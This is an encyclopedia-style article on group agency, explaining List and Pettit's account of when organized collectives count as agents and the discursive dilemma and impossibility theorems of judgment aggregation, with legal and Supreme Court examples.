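# Group agency: whether organized collectives can hold coherent attitudes

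## What makes a group an agent

Group agency is the capacity of an organized body of people to form judgments and goals collectively and to act on them. The usual candidates are courts, companies, churches, trade unions, political parties and states. People readily say that a court thinks a statute invalid, that a company intends to raise its profits, or that a people wants a change of government. Philosophers question whether such sentences can be literally true, because "think", "intend" and "want" normally apply to creatures with minds. They also ask whether a group's attitudes, if it has any, can fit together as a single person's mostly do. These questions belong to social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what social things are. They also matter to law and politics, where courts fine companies and governments hold one another to treaties that earlier governments signed.

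In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that there really are group agents over and above the individuals who belong to them. On the opposite view, "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is shorthand for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders have that intention. A 2024 encyclopedia entry by Shussett, also titled *Group Agency*, describes List and Pettit's way of deriving group attitudes from individual ones as the norm in the field.

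The case for taking talk of group beliefs and goals literally rests partly on the practice of the social sciences. List (2021) points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that economists apply the same models of rational choice to firms as to individuals. Some theorists of international relations do the same for states, for example when they treat the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. List reasons that if researchers cannot explain what a firm does without ascribing goals and beliefs to it, they have a provisional justification for thinking that the firm has them, much as physicists are justified in believing in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena otherwise. The justification is provisional because a better theory might not need the ascription. A critic can also deny that the ascription is needed in the first place, and hold that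 a sufficiently detailed account of the managers and shareholders would explain everything. The argument also needs a definition of "agent" before anyone can tell which groups it covers.

### The functional definition of an agent

List and Pettit define an agent by three features. It has representational states, such as a person's beliefs, which register how things are in its surroundings. It has motivational states, such as desires and goals, which specify how things are to be. And it can process these states and act on them, intervening when its surroundings, as it represents them, don't match its goals. Someone who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and therefore walks to the kitchen has all three. The view that belief and desire together produce action goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

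Their own example is a small robot, much simpler than a person, that moves about on a table top. Its one goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles there upright. Its receptors scan the objects and register whether each is upright or on its side. When a bottle has fallen over, the robot rolls towards it, grasps it and levers it up, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. The robot therefore has representations from its scans, a goal, and the capacity to act through its wheels, grippers and levers.

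A robot can fail and still be an agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) distinguishes two such failures. Odd lighting may mislead the robot's receptors about where a bottle is, which is a failure of representation. Or the robot may register the bottle correctly but knock it off the table, which is a failure of action. An agent must be reliable in both respects under normal circumstances, though not perfect. Steady movement towards an end is not enough for agency. A sunflower keeps its face to the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to count the plant as an agent because it copes only with the changing angle of the light.

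This definition is functional, meaning that whether something is an agent depends on how its internal states interact with its surroundings, not on what it is made of. Lacking a brain therefore does not by itself disqualify a group. A company's sales reports might represent the market, its adopted budget might set its goals, and its employees might act on both. List adds that agents differ enormously above this minimum. Unlike a robot that rights bottles, adult humans have emotions, hopes and fears, and can reason about what they ought to do.

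Some philosophers think the minimum is too low. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) objects that the robot has beliefs and desires only metaphorically, so the functional story explains its movements without making it an agent in the full sense. The two sides agree about what the robot does and about the role of beliefs and desires in causing action, but disagree about whether playing the causal role of a belief is enough to be a belief. Anyone who demands more than the right causal organization must deny that the robot is an agent and then needs a separate reason to count a company as one, while those who accept the robot face no such general obstacle and can go on to ask which groups have the right organization.

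### Passengers, rescuers and a church

The passengers in a subway carriage do not have group agency. They are an unorganized collection, with no shared procedure for forming judgments or acting as one. According to Vogel's (2020) *Saying “We” rather than “I”*, List and Pettit put such passengers at the loosest end of their classification because the collection becomes a different one each time somebody boards or gets off. Each passenger has beliefs and goals, and attributing a further set to the passengers as a group would not help an observer explain what happens in the carriage.

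Pettit describes strangers on a beach who see a child in trouble in the water. They all recognize the danger and want to save the child, but nobody is able or willing to do it alone. It is obvious to everyone that the plan should be to form a human chain into the water, and that anyone who starts will find enough others to join. So they link hands and bring the child in. This is a joint action, something that several people do together with a common aim, though theories of shared intention differ over what exactly unites them. For the few minutes of the rescue, it is natural to say that the group wanted to save the child and believed that a chain would work.

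Pettit nevertheless denies that the rescuers are a group agent, because they had a plan for one situation and no means, as a group, of producing another. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff edge, one could guess what such helpful individuals might have thought of. But nothing in the way the group is organized settles what it would have done, and there may be no definite answer.

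When a church's building burns down, its members may never have discussed fire, but the church still has purposes that outlast the building, a council or bishop with power to decide, and rules about who may spend money and on what. There is at least a rough fact about how it would find somewhere else to worship. Pettit says such a body has a higher-level plan for making plans, which the beach group lacks. It can revise its attitudes as circumstances change, and keep doing so as members come and go.

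He calls this capacity purposive flexibility, the ability to pursue goals across varied situations, guided by representations of each situation. A group agent is therefore a group organized to form representations and goals and to act on them across varied situations. The rescuers acted together and succeeded, but as a group they could not have adapted their goal to a different emergency. List likewise says that workers on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, do not form a group agent just by doing so. Joint action may be part of group agency, since organizations constantly rely on it, but it is not sufficient.

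The boundary between group agents and other groups is not sharp. Pettit appeals to what "intuitively" counts as a significant variety of situations and names no threshold. He also limits his claim about companies and churches to the situations they are organized to handle. A chess club, for example, has no settled way of responding to an invasion. If the beach rescuers began to meet every weekend, chose a captain and agreed on rules for different emergencies, they would gradually become a group agent, and any exact date for the change would be arbitrary.

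A group with a lasting identity still needs this flexibility to be an agent. List and Pettit distinguish passing collections from groups that stay the same group when their membership changes, and they hold that only the lasting groups can become agents. Vogel finds the distinction puzzling because it seems to favor all the third-born children in the world, who share a property, over ten people who have just saved a child together. This is a fair objection to the classification, but it weakens the account of agency less, because third-born children have no way of deciding anything as a group and so are not a group agent either.

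### Organizational structure

The church has an organizational structure, meaning rules, roles and conventions by which a group decides and acts, and the third-born children do not. The idea is older than List and Pettit's theory. Pettit notes that it corresponds broadly to what the philosopher Peter French, in a 1979 article on the corporation as a moral person, called a corporation's internal decision structure. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarizes French's version as having two parts. An organizational chart lays out who holds which position and who answers to whom, and decision rules determine what counts as a decision of the corporation. Together they subordinate and combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision.

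So one event can have two correct descriptions. A purchasing manager signs a form at her desk, and because of her position and the rules about who may commit funds, the company has bought a fleet of vans. If she signs without authority, she has only written on a piece of paper, whatever she intended. French concluded that a corporation is itself an agent, with agency beyond the sum of its members'. The example doesn't establish this, since a skeptic can accept both descriptions and still say that only the manager acted. But the structure does explain how a group can keep definite dispositions through a complete change of staff, which purposive flexibility requires.

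A group's formal structure has no effect unless its members go along with it. Ant colonies and beehives adjust to new nesting sites, food sources and enemies much as a single animal would, but Pettit notes that the insects follow more or less mechanical programs. Members of a human group, he argues, must each play a part knowingly, not by reflex, and accept that others will play theirs. He calls this acquiescence, which is weaker than consent. A worker who takes a factory job to avoid starvation does not take it voluntarily, but she acquiesces in Pettit's sense because she knows that her work contributes to what the firm does. List observes that a group can be an agent despite deep conflict over its direction, so long as observers still need to ascribe agency to the whole to explain its behavior.

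### Agendas, judgment sets and procedures

If a group's members may disagree, it needs a structure that turns their views into one it can act on. Judgment aggregation is the study of how this can happen. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. An agenda is the set of connected propositions on which a group must take a position. A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that a person or group accepts. An aggregation procedure is a rule that turns the members' judgment sets into one for the group.

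Suppose that a parish council has three members, Ana, Ben and Carla, and that its agenda consists of three propositions together with their negations:

- p: the church roof needs replacing this year.
- q: the parish can afford to replace it this year.
- p and q: the roof needs replacing this year and the parish can afford it.

A judgment set is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. It is consistent if everything in it could be true at once. If the agenda is p, q, and "p and q", there are eight complete judgment sets, but only four are consistent, because the answers to p and q determine the answer to their conjunction. The set "yes to p, yes to q, no to p and q" is inconsistent even though any two of its answers are compatible, so checking the answers only in pairs would miss the inconsistency.

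Ana and Ben accept all three propositions. Carla agrees about the roof but thinks that the parish cannot afford the work. Here are three procedures that the council might use, each applied to the same opinions:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Carla | yes | no | no |
| Majority vote on each proposition | yes | yes | yes |
| Accept only what all members accept | yes | no position | no position |
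| Adopt Carla's judgments as the council's | yes | no | no |

The majority procedure gives the council a consistent and complete judgment set. The unanimity procedure gives a consistent set with two gaps, and the council still cannot tell whether to hire a roofer. Adopting Carla's judgments gives a consistent and complete set whenever Carla has one, but ignores Ana and Ben. The group's attitudes therefore depend on both its procedure and its members' opinions.

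Completeness matters because the group has to act on the propositions on its agenda. Consistency matters for a more basic reason. An agent that accepts both p and not-p cannot be guided by what it accepts. If the council holds both that the roof needs replacing and that it does not, it has a reason to sign the contract and a reason not to, and nothing in its view favors one over the other. The less obvious inconsistency in "yes, yes, no" does the same harm. A treasurer who relied on the first two answers would pay the roofer, a secretary who relied on the third would cancel the order, and both would be carrying out the council's judgment.

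People hold contradictory beliefs all the time and remain agents, but a person who notices a contradiction can feel the pressure of it and give something up. Pettit worries about a group that settles its attitudes issue by issue by a voting rule, with no further step. Such a group would be stuck with its contradiction, even if it caused trouble or someone pointed it out. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly claims that an account of agents in general should include mechanisms that promote consistency among their representations and unity of purpose in their behavior, and that a system becomes more of an agent as these mechanisms become more sophisticated. On this view, a group can remain an agent despite an occasional contradiction if it has some way of finding and repairing it.

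A group's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Majority voting worked well for the parish council, but with a different spread of opinions, a majority of three consistent people can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit calls this conflict the discursive dilemma.

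## How consistent members can produce an inconsistent group

### The contract case

The standard example of the discursive dilemma comes from law. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied how courts with several judges reach a verdict, imagined a plaintiff who sues for breach of contract before three judges. Legal doctrine makes the defendant liable if and only if two things are true: the parties' agreement was a valid contract, and the defendant breached it. The judges' opinions are as follows:

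| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three judges apply the doctrine correctly. Judge A finds a valid contract and a breach, and so finds the defendant liable. Judge B finds a valid contract but no breach. Judge C finds that the defendant broke the agreement but that it was not a valid contract. Yet two of the three find a valid contract, two find a breach, and two deny liability.

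If the court takes a single vote on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If it votes separately on the contract and the breach, and then applies the doctrine to the results, the defendant loses. The defendant can argue that most of the judges think she owes nothing, and the plaintiff can reply that the court has found everything the law requires for liability. Kornhauser named this conflict the doctrinal paradox in 1992. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that Vacca had given a similar example in 1921.

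The conflict depends on the form of the doctrine. In *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, Friedman and Weymark (2021) point out that a valid contract and a breach might be sufficient but not necessary for liability. Judge B or Judge C could then hold the defendant liable on some other ground, and if either did, both ways of voting would lead to the same verdict.

### From a legal paradox to a general dilemma

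Kornhauser and Sager compared two ways of deciding a case, while List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, focus more on the bottom row of the table. A court that votes on all three questions and keeps every result holds that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. These judgments are inconsistent under the doctrine, although each judge's own judgments are consistent.

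The same thing can happen without any legal doctrine. In one of List's examples, the members of a government vote on whether they can afford a budget deficit, whether they should spend more on health care if they can afford a deficit, and whether they should spend more on health care. A third accept all three propositions. Another third think the deficit is affordable but reject the other two. The remaining third accept only the "if" statement. Each member is consistent, but two-thirds think the deficit is affordable, two-thirds think they should spend more on health care if it is, and two-thirds oppose spending more.

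Pettit's broader name for the problem, the discursive dilemma, fits because any group that discusses the reasons for its decisions can face it. A group that decides each question by its members' votes on it protects responsiveness, meaning how closely its position on each question follows theirs, but risks contradicting itself. To guarantee collective rationality, meaning a consistent and complete judgment set, the group must sometimes override a majority. In an extreme case of Pettit's, majorities accept every premise for a conclusion that all the members reject.

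Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction between just two propositions, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If a majority accepts p and a majority accepts q, somebody accepts both, and since that person is consistent, p and q must be compatible. Three propositions accepted by majorities can contradict each other, because three majorities need not have a member in common. For example, judges A and B may find that there was a contract, A and C that there was a breach, and B and C that there is no liability, though no judge holds all three views.

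The danger therefore exists only if the agenda contains three or more propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed. List calls such a set minimally inconsistent, and an agenda that contains one of at least three propositions non-simple. On any non-simple agenda, some combination of consistent individual opinions produces inconsistent majority judgments. On any other agenda, majority voting is safe apart from ties. The parish council's agenda in the previous section was also non-simple, and the council avoided a contradiction only because Ana and Ben agreed on everything.

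### The 2002 impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no procedure can solve the problem if it shares a few general features with majority voting. A two-thirds rule or a more complicated formula could therefore solve it only if it lacked at least one of those features.

Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people. The agenda includes at least two distinct atomic propositions, P and Q, meaning propositions not built from others with words such as "and" or "not". It also includes "P and Q", and the negation of every proposition on it. The result also holds if the agenda has "P or Q" or "if P then Q" instead of "P and Q". In the contract case, liability takes the place of "P and Q".

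List and Pettit assume that each member's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed, and ask for a procedure that always gives the group a judgment set with the same three properties. A set is deductively closed if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others in it. Completeness means the same as it did for the parish council, but consistency is weaker here and requires only that the set never contain both a proposition and its negation. The set "P, Q, not (P and Q)" is consistent in this weaker sense, but it is not deductively closed, because "P and Q" follows from P and Q and is missing. Consistency and deductive closure together rule out every hidden contradiction of this kind.

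They then place three conditions on the procedure. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of judgment sets that the members might hold, as long as each set has the three properties. This condition is attractive because a group adopts its procedure before it knows what its members will think. A procedure that works only when opinions line up in certain ways could fail in the disputes that most need settling.

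Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if the members swap judgment sets. The result can depend on how many judges think the contract was valid, but not on which ones. This rules out giving the chair a casting vote or adopting one person's opinions as the group's.

Systematicity requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. If the support of Judges A and B is enough to establish that there was a contract, it must also be enough to establish a breach or to deny liability. List and Pettit present this requirement as even-handed, since no question then gets special weight in settling the others.

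The theorem is that no aggregation procedure satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set. Majority voting satisfies all three conditions but sometimes yields an inconsistent set. A rule that accepts only what every member accepts also satisfies them, but it leaves the set incomplete when members disagree.

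The theorem holds even though real people seldom have complete and consistent opinions. If no procedure succeeds with perfectly rational members, none can succeed when it must also handle members whose opinions are incomplete or inconsistent.

Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge, as List and Pettit acknowledge. In the contract case, liability depends on whether there was a contract and a breach, so it is odd to insist that the judges' views on those two matters should affect the court's view of liability only through each judge's vote on that question. Someone can accept the proof and take it as a reason to treat premises and conclusions differently, as the premise-based procedure does.

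### Why the theorem holds

The contract case contains nearly the whole proof. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach", and suppose that some procedure meets all the requirements.

1. By systematicity, the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts it. By anonymity, it does not matter who they are, only how many. So if two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must accept both or neither.
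2. By universal domain, the procedure must work for the opinions of Judges A, B and C. P has two supporters (A and B), Q has two (A and C), and "not (P and Q)" has two (B and C). The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them.
3. Suppose that it accepts all three. Then deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, because this follows from P and Q. But the court has also accepted "not (P and Q)", so its judgment set is inconsistent.
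4. Suppose that it accepts none of them. Because it does not accept "not (P and Q)", completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it does not.

Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so no such procedure exists for three people. The proof extends to any larger odd number by adding pairs of members, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of P, Q and "not (P and Q)", so the three totals stay equal and the same argument applies.

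With an even number of members, exactly half can accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both or neither, and completeness forces it to accept both. This part of the proof relies on a tie, but the theorem is not just about tied votes, because no proposition is tied in the proof for odd numbers.

The argument does not depend on majority rule. It would apply just as well if a proposition passed with the support of one member in ten.

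### Weaker conditions and dictatorship

Anonymity and systematicity are strong requirements, and many respectable organizations violate them. Companies usually count votes by shares, and some committees let the chair break ties. Later researchers therefore asked whether weaker conditions would allow a good procedure.

One replacement for anonymity is non-dictatorship. A procedure is a dictatorship if the group's judgment set is always that of one particular member. Voting by shares violates anonymity, because the members' identities matter, but it is not a dictatorship unless one shareholder always prevails. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees proved in 2006 that, on the same kind of agenda, the only procedures that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity are dictatorships.

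The contract case shows how power can end up with one person. Call a set of members a winning coalition if the group accepts any proposition that those members and no others accept. Suppose Judges A and B form a winning coalition, and so do Judges A and C. In the table, only A and B accept that there was a contract, and only A and C accept that there was a breach, so the court accepts both. To be consistent, it must then find the defendant liable. But only Judge A accepts liability, so Judge A alone must be a winning coalition.

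The same reasoning shows that, in a group of any size, the members whom two winning coalitions have in common must themselves be a winning coalition. Majority voting fails because majorities don't have this property. If a procedure does have it, repeatedly taking the members that winning coalitions have in common gives smaller and smaller winning coalitions, until a single member belongs to all of them and decides everything. The full proof also has to show that a winning coalition stays winning when more members join it, and that when one set of members is not winning, the rest of the group is.

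Systematicity combines two requirements. Independence requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition. Neutrality requires the group to use the same criterion for every proposition. Without neutrality, a group can use a stricter criterion for some propositions than for others, for example by requiring more votes to establish a breach than to deny one.

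This is enough to escape the impossibility on the contract agenda. Suppose the court accepts each proposition (that there was a contract, that there was a breach, that the defendant is liable) only if all three judges accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. All three judges accept liability exactly when all three accept both premises, so the court never contradicts itself. It decides each proposition separately and gives every judge equal weight. But any single judge can block a finding of liability, which may suit a criminal trial better than a contract dispute.

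The escape isn't available on agendas with denser logical connections. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman identified exactly which agendas these are, a result that Franz Dietrich and List had also partly proved. The agenda must be "totally blocked", meaning that a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on it to any other, where each step may use further propositions from the agenda as assumptions. The contract agenda doesn't have this property, because no chain leads from a denial, such as "there was no contract", to a positive finding, such as "there was a breach". The agenda must also have a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent if some even number of its propositions are negated. Nearly all non-simple agendas meet this second requirement.

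The theorem adds a condition called unanimity preservation, under which the group adopts any judgment set that all its members share. Some of the results, as List presents them, are:

| Agenda | Conditions, besides universal domain and collective rationality | Procedures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, "P and Q", and their negations | systematicity and anonymity | none |
| P, Q, "P and Q", and their negations | systematicity | dictatorships |
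| Totally blocked, with the even-number property | independence and unanimity preservation | dictatorships |

Independence is thus the condition mostly responsible for the inconsistency. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, argues that giving up independence is the most compelling way to avoid it.

These results resemble a theorem about preferences that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered a group that must rank three or more options based on its members' rankings. He showed that no procedure always gives a coherent group ranking if it admits every combination of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, ranks each pair of options only by how the members rank that pair, and is not a dictatorship. The Marquis de Condorcet had described a related paradox in the 18th century. If one person prefers x to y to z, another y to z to x, and a third z to x to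 y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Like the court's three judgments, these majority preferences form a minimally inconsistent set. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) show that neither their theorem nor Arrow's is a simple consequence of the other. A preference for x over y can be recast as the judgment that x is better than y, but they find no obvious translation in the opposite direction. Dokow and Holzman's later theorem, however, yields Arrow's for rankings without ties, because an agenda of comparisons between three options, such as "x is better than y", is totally blocked and has the even-number property.

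### From yes/no questions to quantities

Many groups have to estimate numbers instead of answering yes or no. A natural procedure is to take the average or the median (the middle value) of the members' estimates. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that this runs into the same difficulty. Their example is a panel of three experts who forecast a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and gross domestic product (GDP). All three agree that GDP is productivity times the number of workers.

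| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert has multiplied correctly, but the panel's figures are inconsistent. The median productivity times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion, about 5 percent more. Using averages instead gives 3,090 billion, but the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. A finance ministry that used all three medians would have two different GDP figures for the same economy.

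Dietrich and List prove that the fault does not lie with the median or the average in particular. They set out six conditions for a procedure that turns individual estimates, which they call evaluations, into collective ones:

- Universality: the procedure works for every combination of consistent individual evaluations.
- Collective rationality: the group's evaluation is always consistent.
- Anonymity: the procedure treats all members equally.
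- Pairwise neutrality: the procedure favors neither of two evaluations that divide the group. If a subgroup gets its way when it supports one evaluation and everyone else supports the other, it also gets its way when the two sides exchange positions.
- Issuewise independence: the group's estimate of each variable depends only on the members' estimates of that variable.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member gives up her own evaluation and adopts the group's, the group's evaluation does not change.

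No procedure satisfies all six if the problem is non-simple, in the same sense as before but adapted to quantities. A problem is non-simple if there are values for three or more variables that cannot all be correct together but become compatible when any one is left out. The three medians are an example. Any two of them are compatible, but productivity of 106 thousand euros, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion cannot all be correct. By contrast, a panel that estimates tomorrow's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit faces a simple problem, and its median in one scale always converts into its median in the other.

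Every familiar procedure violates at least one condition. The median violates only collective rationality. The average also violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but if a member who said 10 then moves to 15, the average rises above 15. A dictatorship violates anonymity. The panel could also adopt the consistent evaluation closest overall to the members' evaluations, by some measure of distance, but this violates issuewise independence.

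Earlier theorems about quantities covered only problems in which the variables were connected in particular ways. This one applies whenever one variable is a function of two or more others in the way that GDP is, so it covers most economic and climate forecasts. Its weakest assumption is again independence. Dietrich and List themselves ask why the panel's estimate of GDP should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment. Their main defense is that procedures without independence let members gain by misreporting their opinions.

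### How often the conflict arises

An impossibility theorem shows that every procedure of a certain kind fails for some combination of opinions, but it doesn't show that such combinations are common. List calculated how likely they are in a 2002 working paper, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, which became *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). The model has two premises and a conclusion that is true if and only if both premises are. Each member accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, with fixed probabilities and independently of the other members. Majority voting is inconsistent exactly when more than half the group accept each premise but fewer than half accept both.

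If all four judgment sets are equally likely, a court of three judges has a 9.4 percent chance of an inconsistency. The judges must hold the three different views in the contract table, which they can do in six orders, each with a probability of 1 in 64. As the group grows, the chance approaches 25 percent. In a large group, each premise gets a majority about half the time, so both premises do about a quarter of the time. But the share of members who accept both premises stays near a quarter and almost never reaches a majority.

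Small changes in the probabilities make a large difference to the chance of an inconsistency. The table gives this chance for three distributions of opinion. The four figures at the top of each column are the percentages of members who accept both premises, only the first, only the second, and neither.

| Group size | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 30, 25, 25, 20 | 55, 20, 20, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
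| 11 | 21.6% | 32.1% | 29.9% |
| 51 | 25.0% | 58.2% | 23.6% |
| 101 | 25.0% | 71.1% | 15.6% |
| 1,001 | 25.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, 55 percent of people accept each premise but only 30 percent accept both, and a large group will almost certainly reflect those percentages. In the right-hand column, 55 percent accept both premises, so a large group almost certainly accepts the conclusion too.

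List also asked what happens if the members are trying to find out the truth and are better than chance at it. Suppose that both premises are true and that each member has a 60 percent chance of being right about each. Only about 36 percent will be right about both, so a large group is almost certain to accept both premises and reject the conclusion. To avoid this, members must be right about each premise more than about 71 percent of the time (the square root of one half). This threshold rises with the number of premises, to about 87 percent for five and 93 percent for ten. If at least one premise is false, the risk of inconsistency disappears in large groups, because a majority rejects both that premise and the conclusion. In List's comparison, by contrast, even slight competence makes Condorcet's voting cycles disappear as the group grows.

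These figures depend on the assumption that a member's judgment on one premise is independent of her judgment on the other. List notes that if the members who are right about one premise are always right about the other, the inconsistencies disappear. Real opinions probably fall between these two cases, since people who share a political outlook or a legal philosophy tend to agree on several questions at once. The calculations are therefore better evidence of what makes the conflict likely than of how often it occurs.

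There is less evidence from real votes. List cites a study by Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot. Voters accepted two and rejected one, but fewer than 6 percent of the sampled voters had voted for that combination. The result was consistent, because no other question on the ballot depended on the three. It would have been inconsistent if the state had also asked voters whether they approved of that combination as a whole and they had said no.

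The best-documented cases come from the US Supreme Court. Cohen reports in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) that legal scholars had found roughly twenty in the Court's history. One is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which a company challenged a law that required it to pay for the health care of miners it had employed before it left the coal business in 1965. The company argued that the law violated the Constitution's Takings Clause by taking its property without compensation, and that it was arbitrary enough to violate the Due Process Clause. Either violation would have been enough to strike down the law as applied to the company.

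| | Violates the Takings Clause? | Violates the Due Process Clause? | Unconstitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four justices (O'Connor's opinion) | yes | no | yes |
| Justice Kennedy | no | yes | yes |
| Four justices (Breyer's dissent) | no | no | no |
| Majority | no, 5 to 4 | no, 8 to 1 | yes, 5 to 4 |

The company won, although it lost on both arguments. One successful argument would have been enough for it to win, whereas the contract case requires a "yes" on two premises, but the structure is otherwise the same. The 8 to 1 count relies on Cohen's reading of the four justices behind O'Connor's opinion. They said that they did not need to decide the due process question, but he counts them as rejecting the claim because they made their low opinion of it plain.

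Cohen adds eleven cases that others had overlooked or misclassified, in which the hidden second question is whether to keep an earlier ruling. Suppose four justices think a precedent is sound and covers the case, three think it is sound but does not cover the case, and two think it covers the case but should be overturned. Seven of the nine consider the precedent sound and six think it applies, but only four would follow it. Since almost any case can raise the question of whether to overturn a precedent, Cohen concludes that almost any case could produce the paradox. Friedman and Weymark add a possible twelfth, *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012), depending on how one reads Justice Scalia's separate opinion. They also report that Philippe Mongin and Samuel Ferey have found examples in the deliberations of the French Constitutional Court.

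That makes a little over thirty known cases among the many thousands the Supreme Court has decided. The true number could well be higher, because the justices vote on who wins, not on each legal question, and those who agree with the result may never state their views on a point that their reasoning does not need. Friedman and Weymark quote Mongin's complaint that studies of the paradox fail to distinguish between it being rare and it being hard to recognize. The known cases do show that the conflict occurs in an institution whose members are expert, reason carefully and publish their reasons.

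## Procedures that give a group consistent judgments

To guarantee consistent judgments on connected questions, a group must give up something that majority voting provides. List and Pettit sort the options by which requirement of their theorem the group relaxes. It can relax a condition on the procedure (universal domain, anonymity or systematicity), or it can accept a judgment set that lacks completeness, consistency or deductive closure. They dismiss two of these six options, because a group that tolerated contradictions, or that took a position on everything but ignored what its positions entailed, would have nothing coherent to act on.

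The contract case is a convenient test for the other procedures. Judge A finds both a valid contract and a breach, Judge B finds only the contract, and Judge C finds only the breach, so only A finds the defendant liable.

### Voting on the premises

Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes on the premises and accepts the conclusion that follows from the results. The judges vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it. Majorities answer yes to both, so the court holds the defendant liable. Its judgment set (yes, yes, yes) is consistent and complete.

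This gives up independence, and therefore systematicity. Suppose Judge C came to think there was neither a valid contract nor a breach. She would still deny liability, so two of the three judges would still reject it. But only Judge A would now find a breach, so the court would find for the defendant. The court's position on liability thus depends on what the judges think about other questions.

In the contract case, the law determines which propositions are the premises. In other cases somebody must choose them, and List and Pettit say that no independent criterion distinguishes a premise from a conclusion. One person may be confident of the premises and infer the conclusion, while another is more confident that the conclusion is false and infers that at least one premise is false.

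The choice of premises can decide the outcome. Suppose three engineers must judge whether the north bridge is sound, whether the south bridge is sound, and whether the two are alike (both sound or both unsound). The first engineer thinks both are sound, the second only the north bridge, and the third only the south bridge. Majorities hold that the north bridge is sound, that the south bridge is sound, and that the two are not alike. Any two of the questions could serve as premises, because any combination of answers to them is possible and settles the third.

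| Questions treated as premises | North sound? | South sound? | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and south | yes | yes | yes |
| North and alike | yes | no | no |
| South and alike | no | yes | no |

An engineer with a separate report on each bridge would naturally start by judging each bridge. One who knows that the same firm built both from the same steel might start by judging whether they are alike. Neither makes a logical mistake, but the choice of premises determines which bridge closes, if any does.

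List and Pettit require the premises to be logically independent, so that every combination of answers is possible. Otherwise the votes on the premises could themselves produce a discursive dilemma. If the court also had to rule on damages, and treated contract, breach and liability as three premises for that ruling, its votes on the premises would contradict one another as before. The premises must also be enough to settle every other question. The court cannot determine from its votes on the contract and the breach whether the plaintiff lost any money.

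Some readers of *Group Agency* thought the book favored the premise-based procedure as the general solution. In 2012 List and Pettit replied that they had never meant it to be the only or default method. They were similarly cautious in their 2002 paper, where they recommended giving some propositions priority if the members can agree on which ones, but noted that members will not always agree.

### Voting only on the conclusion

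Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability. The defendant wins two to one, and the court takes no position on the contract or the breach. With only one judgment, the court cannot contradict itself, but its judgment set is incomplete. The procedure also violates systematicity, since a majority settles liability while no amount of support settles the other questions.

The lack of stated reasons matters more here than it would if the plaintiff had won. Anyone could infer the court's reasons from a finding of liability, which entails both a valid contract and a breach, but a finding of no liability leaves open whether the contract, the breach or both were missing. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List gives the example of a university committee that may grant tenure only to someone excellent in both teaching and research. If its three members divide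 as the judges do, a vote on the conclusion denies the candidate tenure, and the committee as a whole cannot tell her which requirement she failed.

Sometimes a group is better off without collective reasons. In another of List's examples, every member of a legislature wants to protect a natural habitat as a national park, but for different reasons, such as its beauty, its rare species, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. No reason has majority support. A direct vote on the park would create it, but a premise-based vote that required a majority for at least one reason would block it, even though every member wants it. Official reasons can also drive supporters away. An atheist environmentalist who would happily vote for the park may object to a declaration that it honors God's creation.

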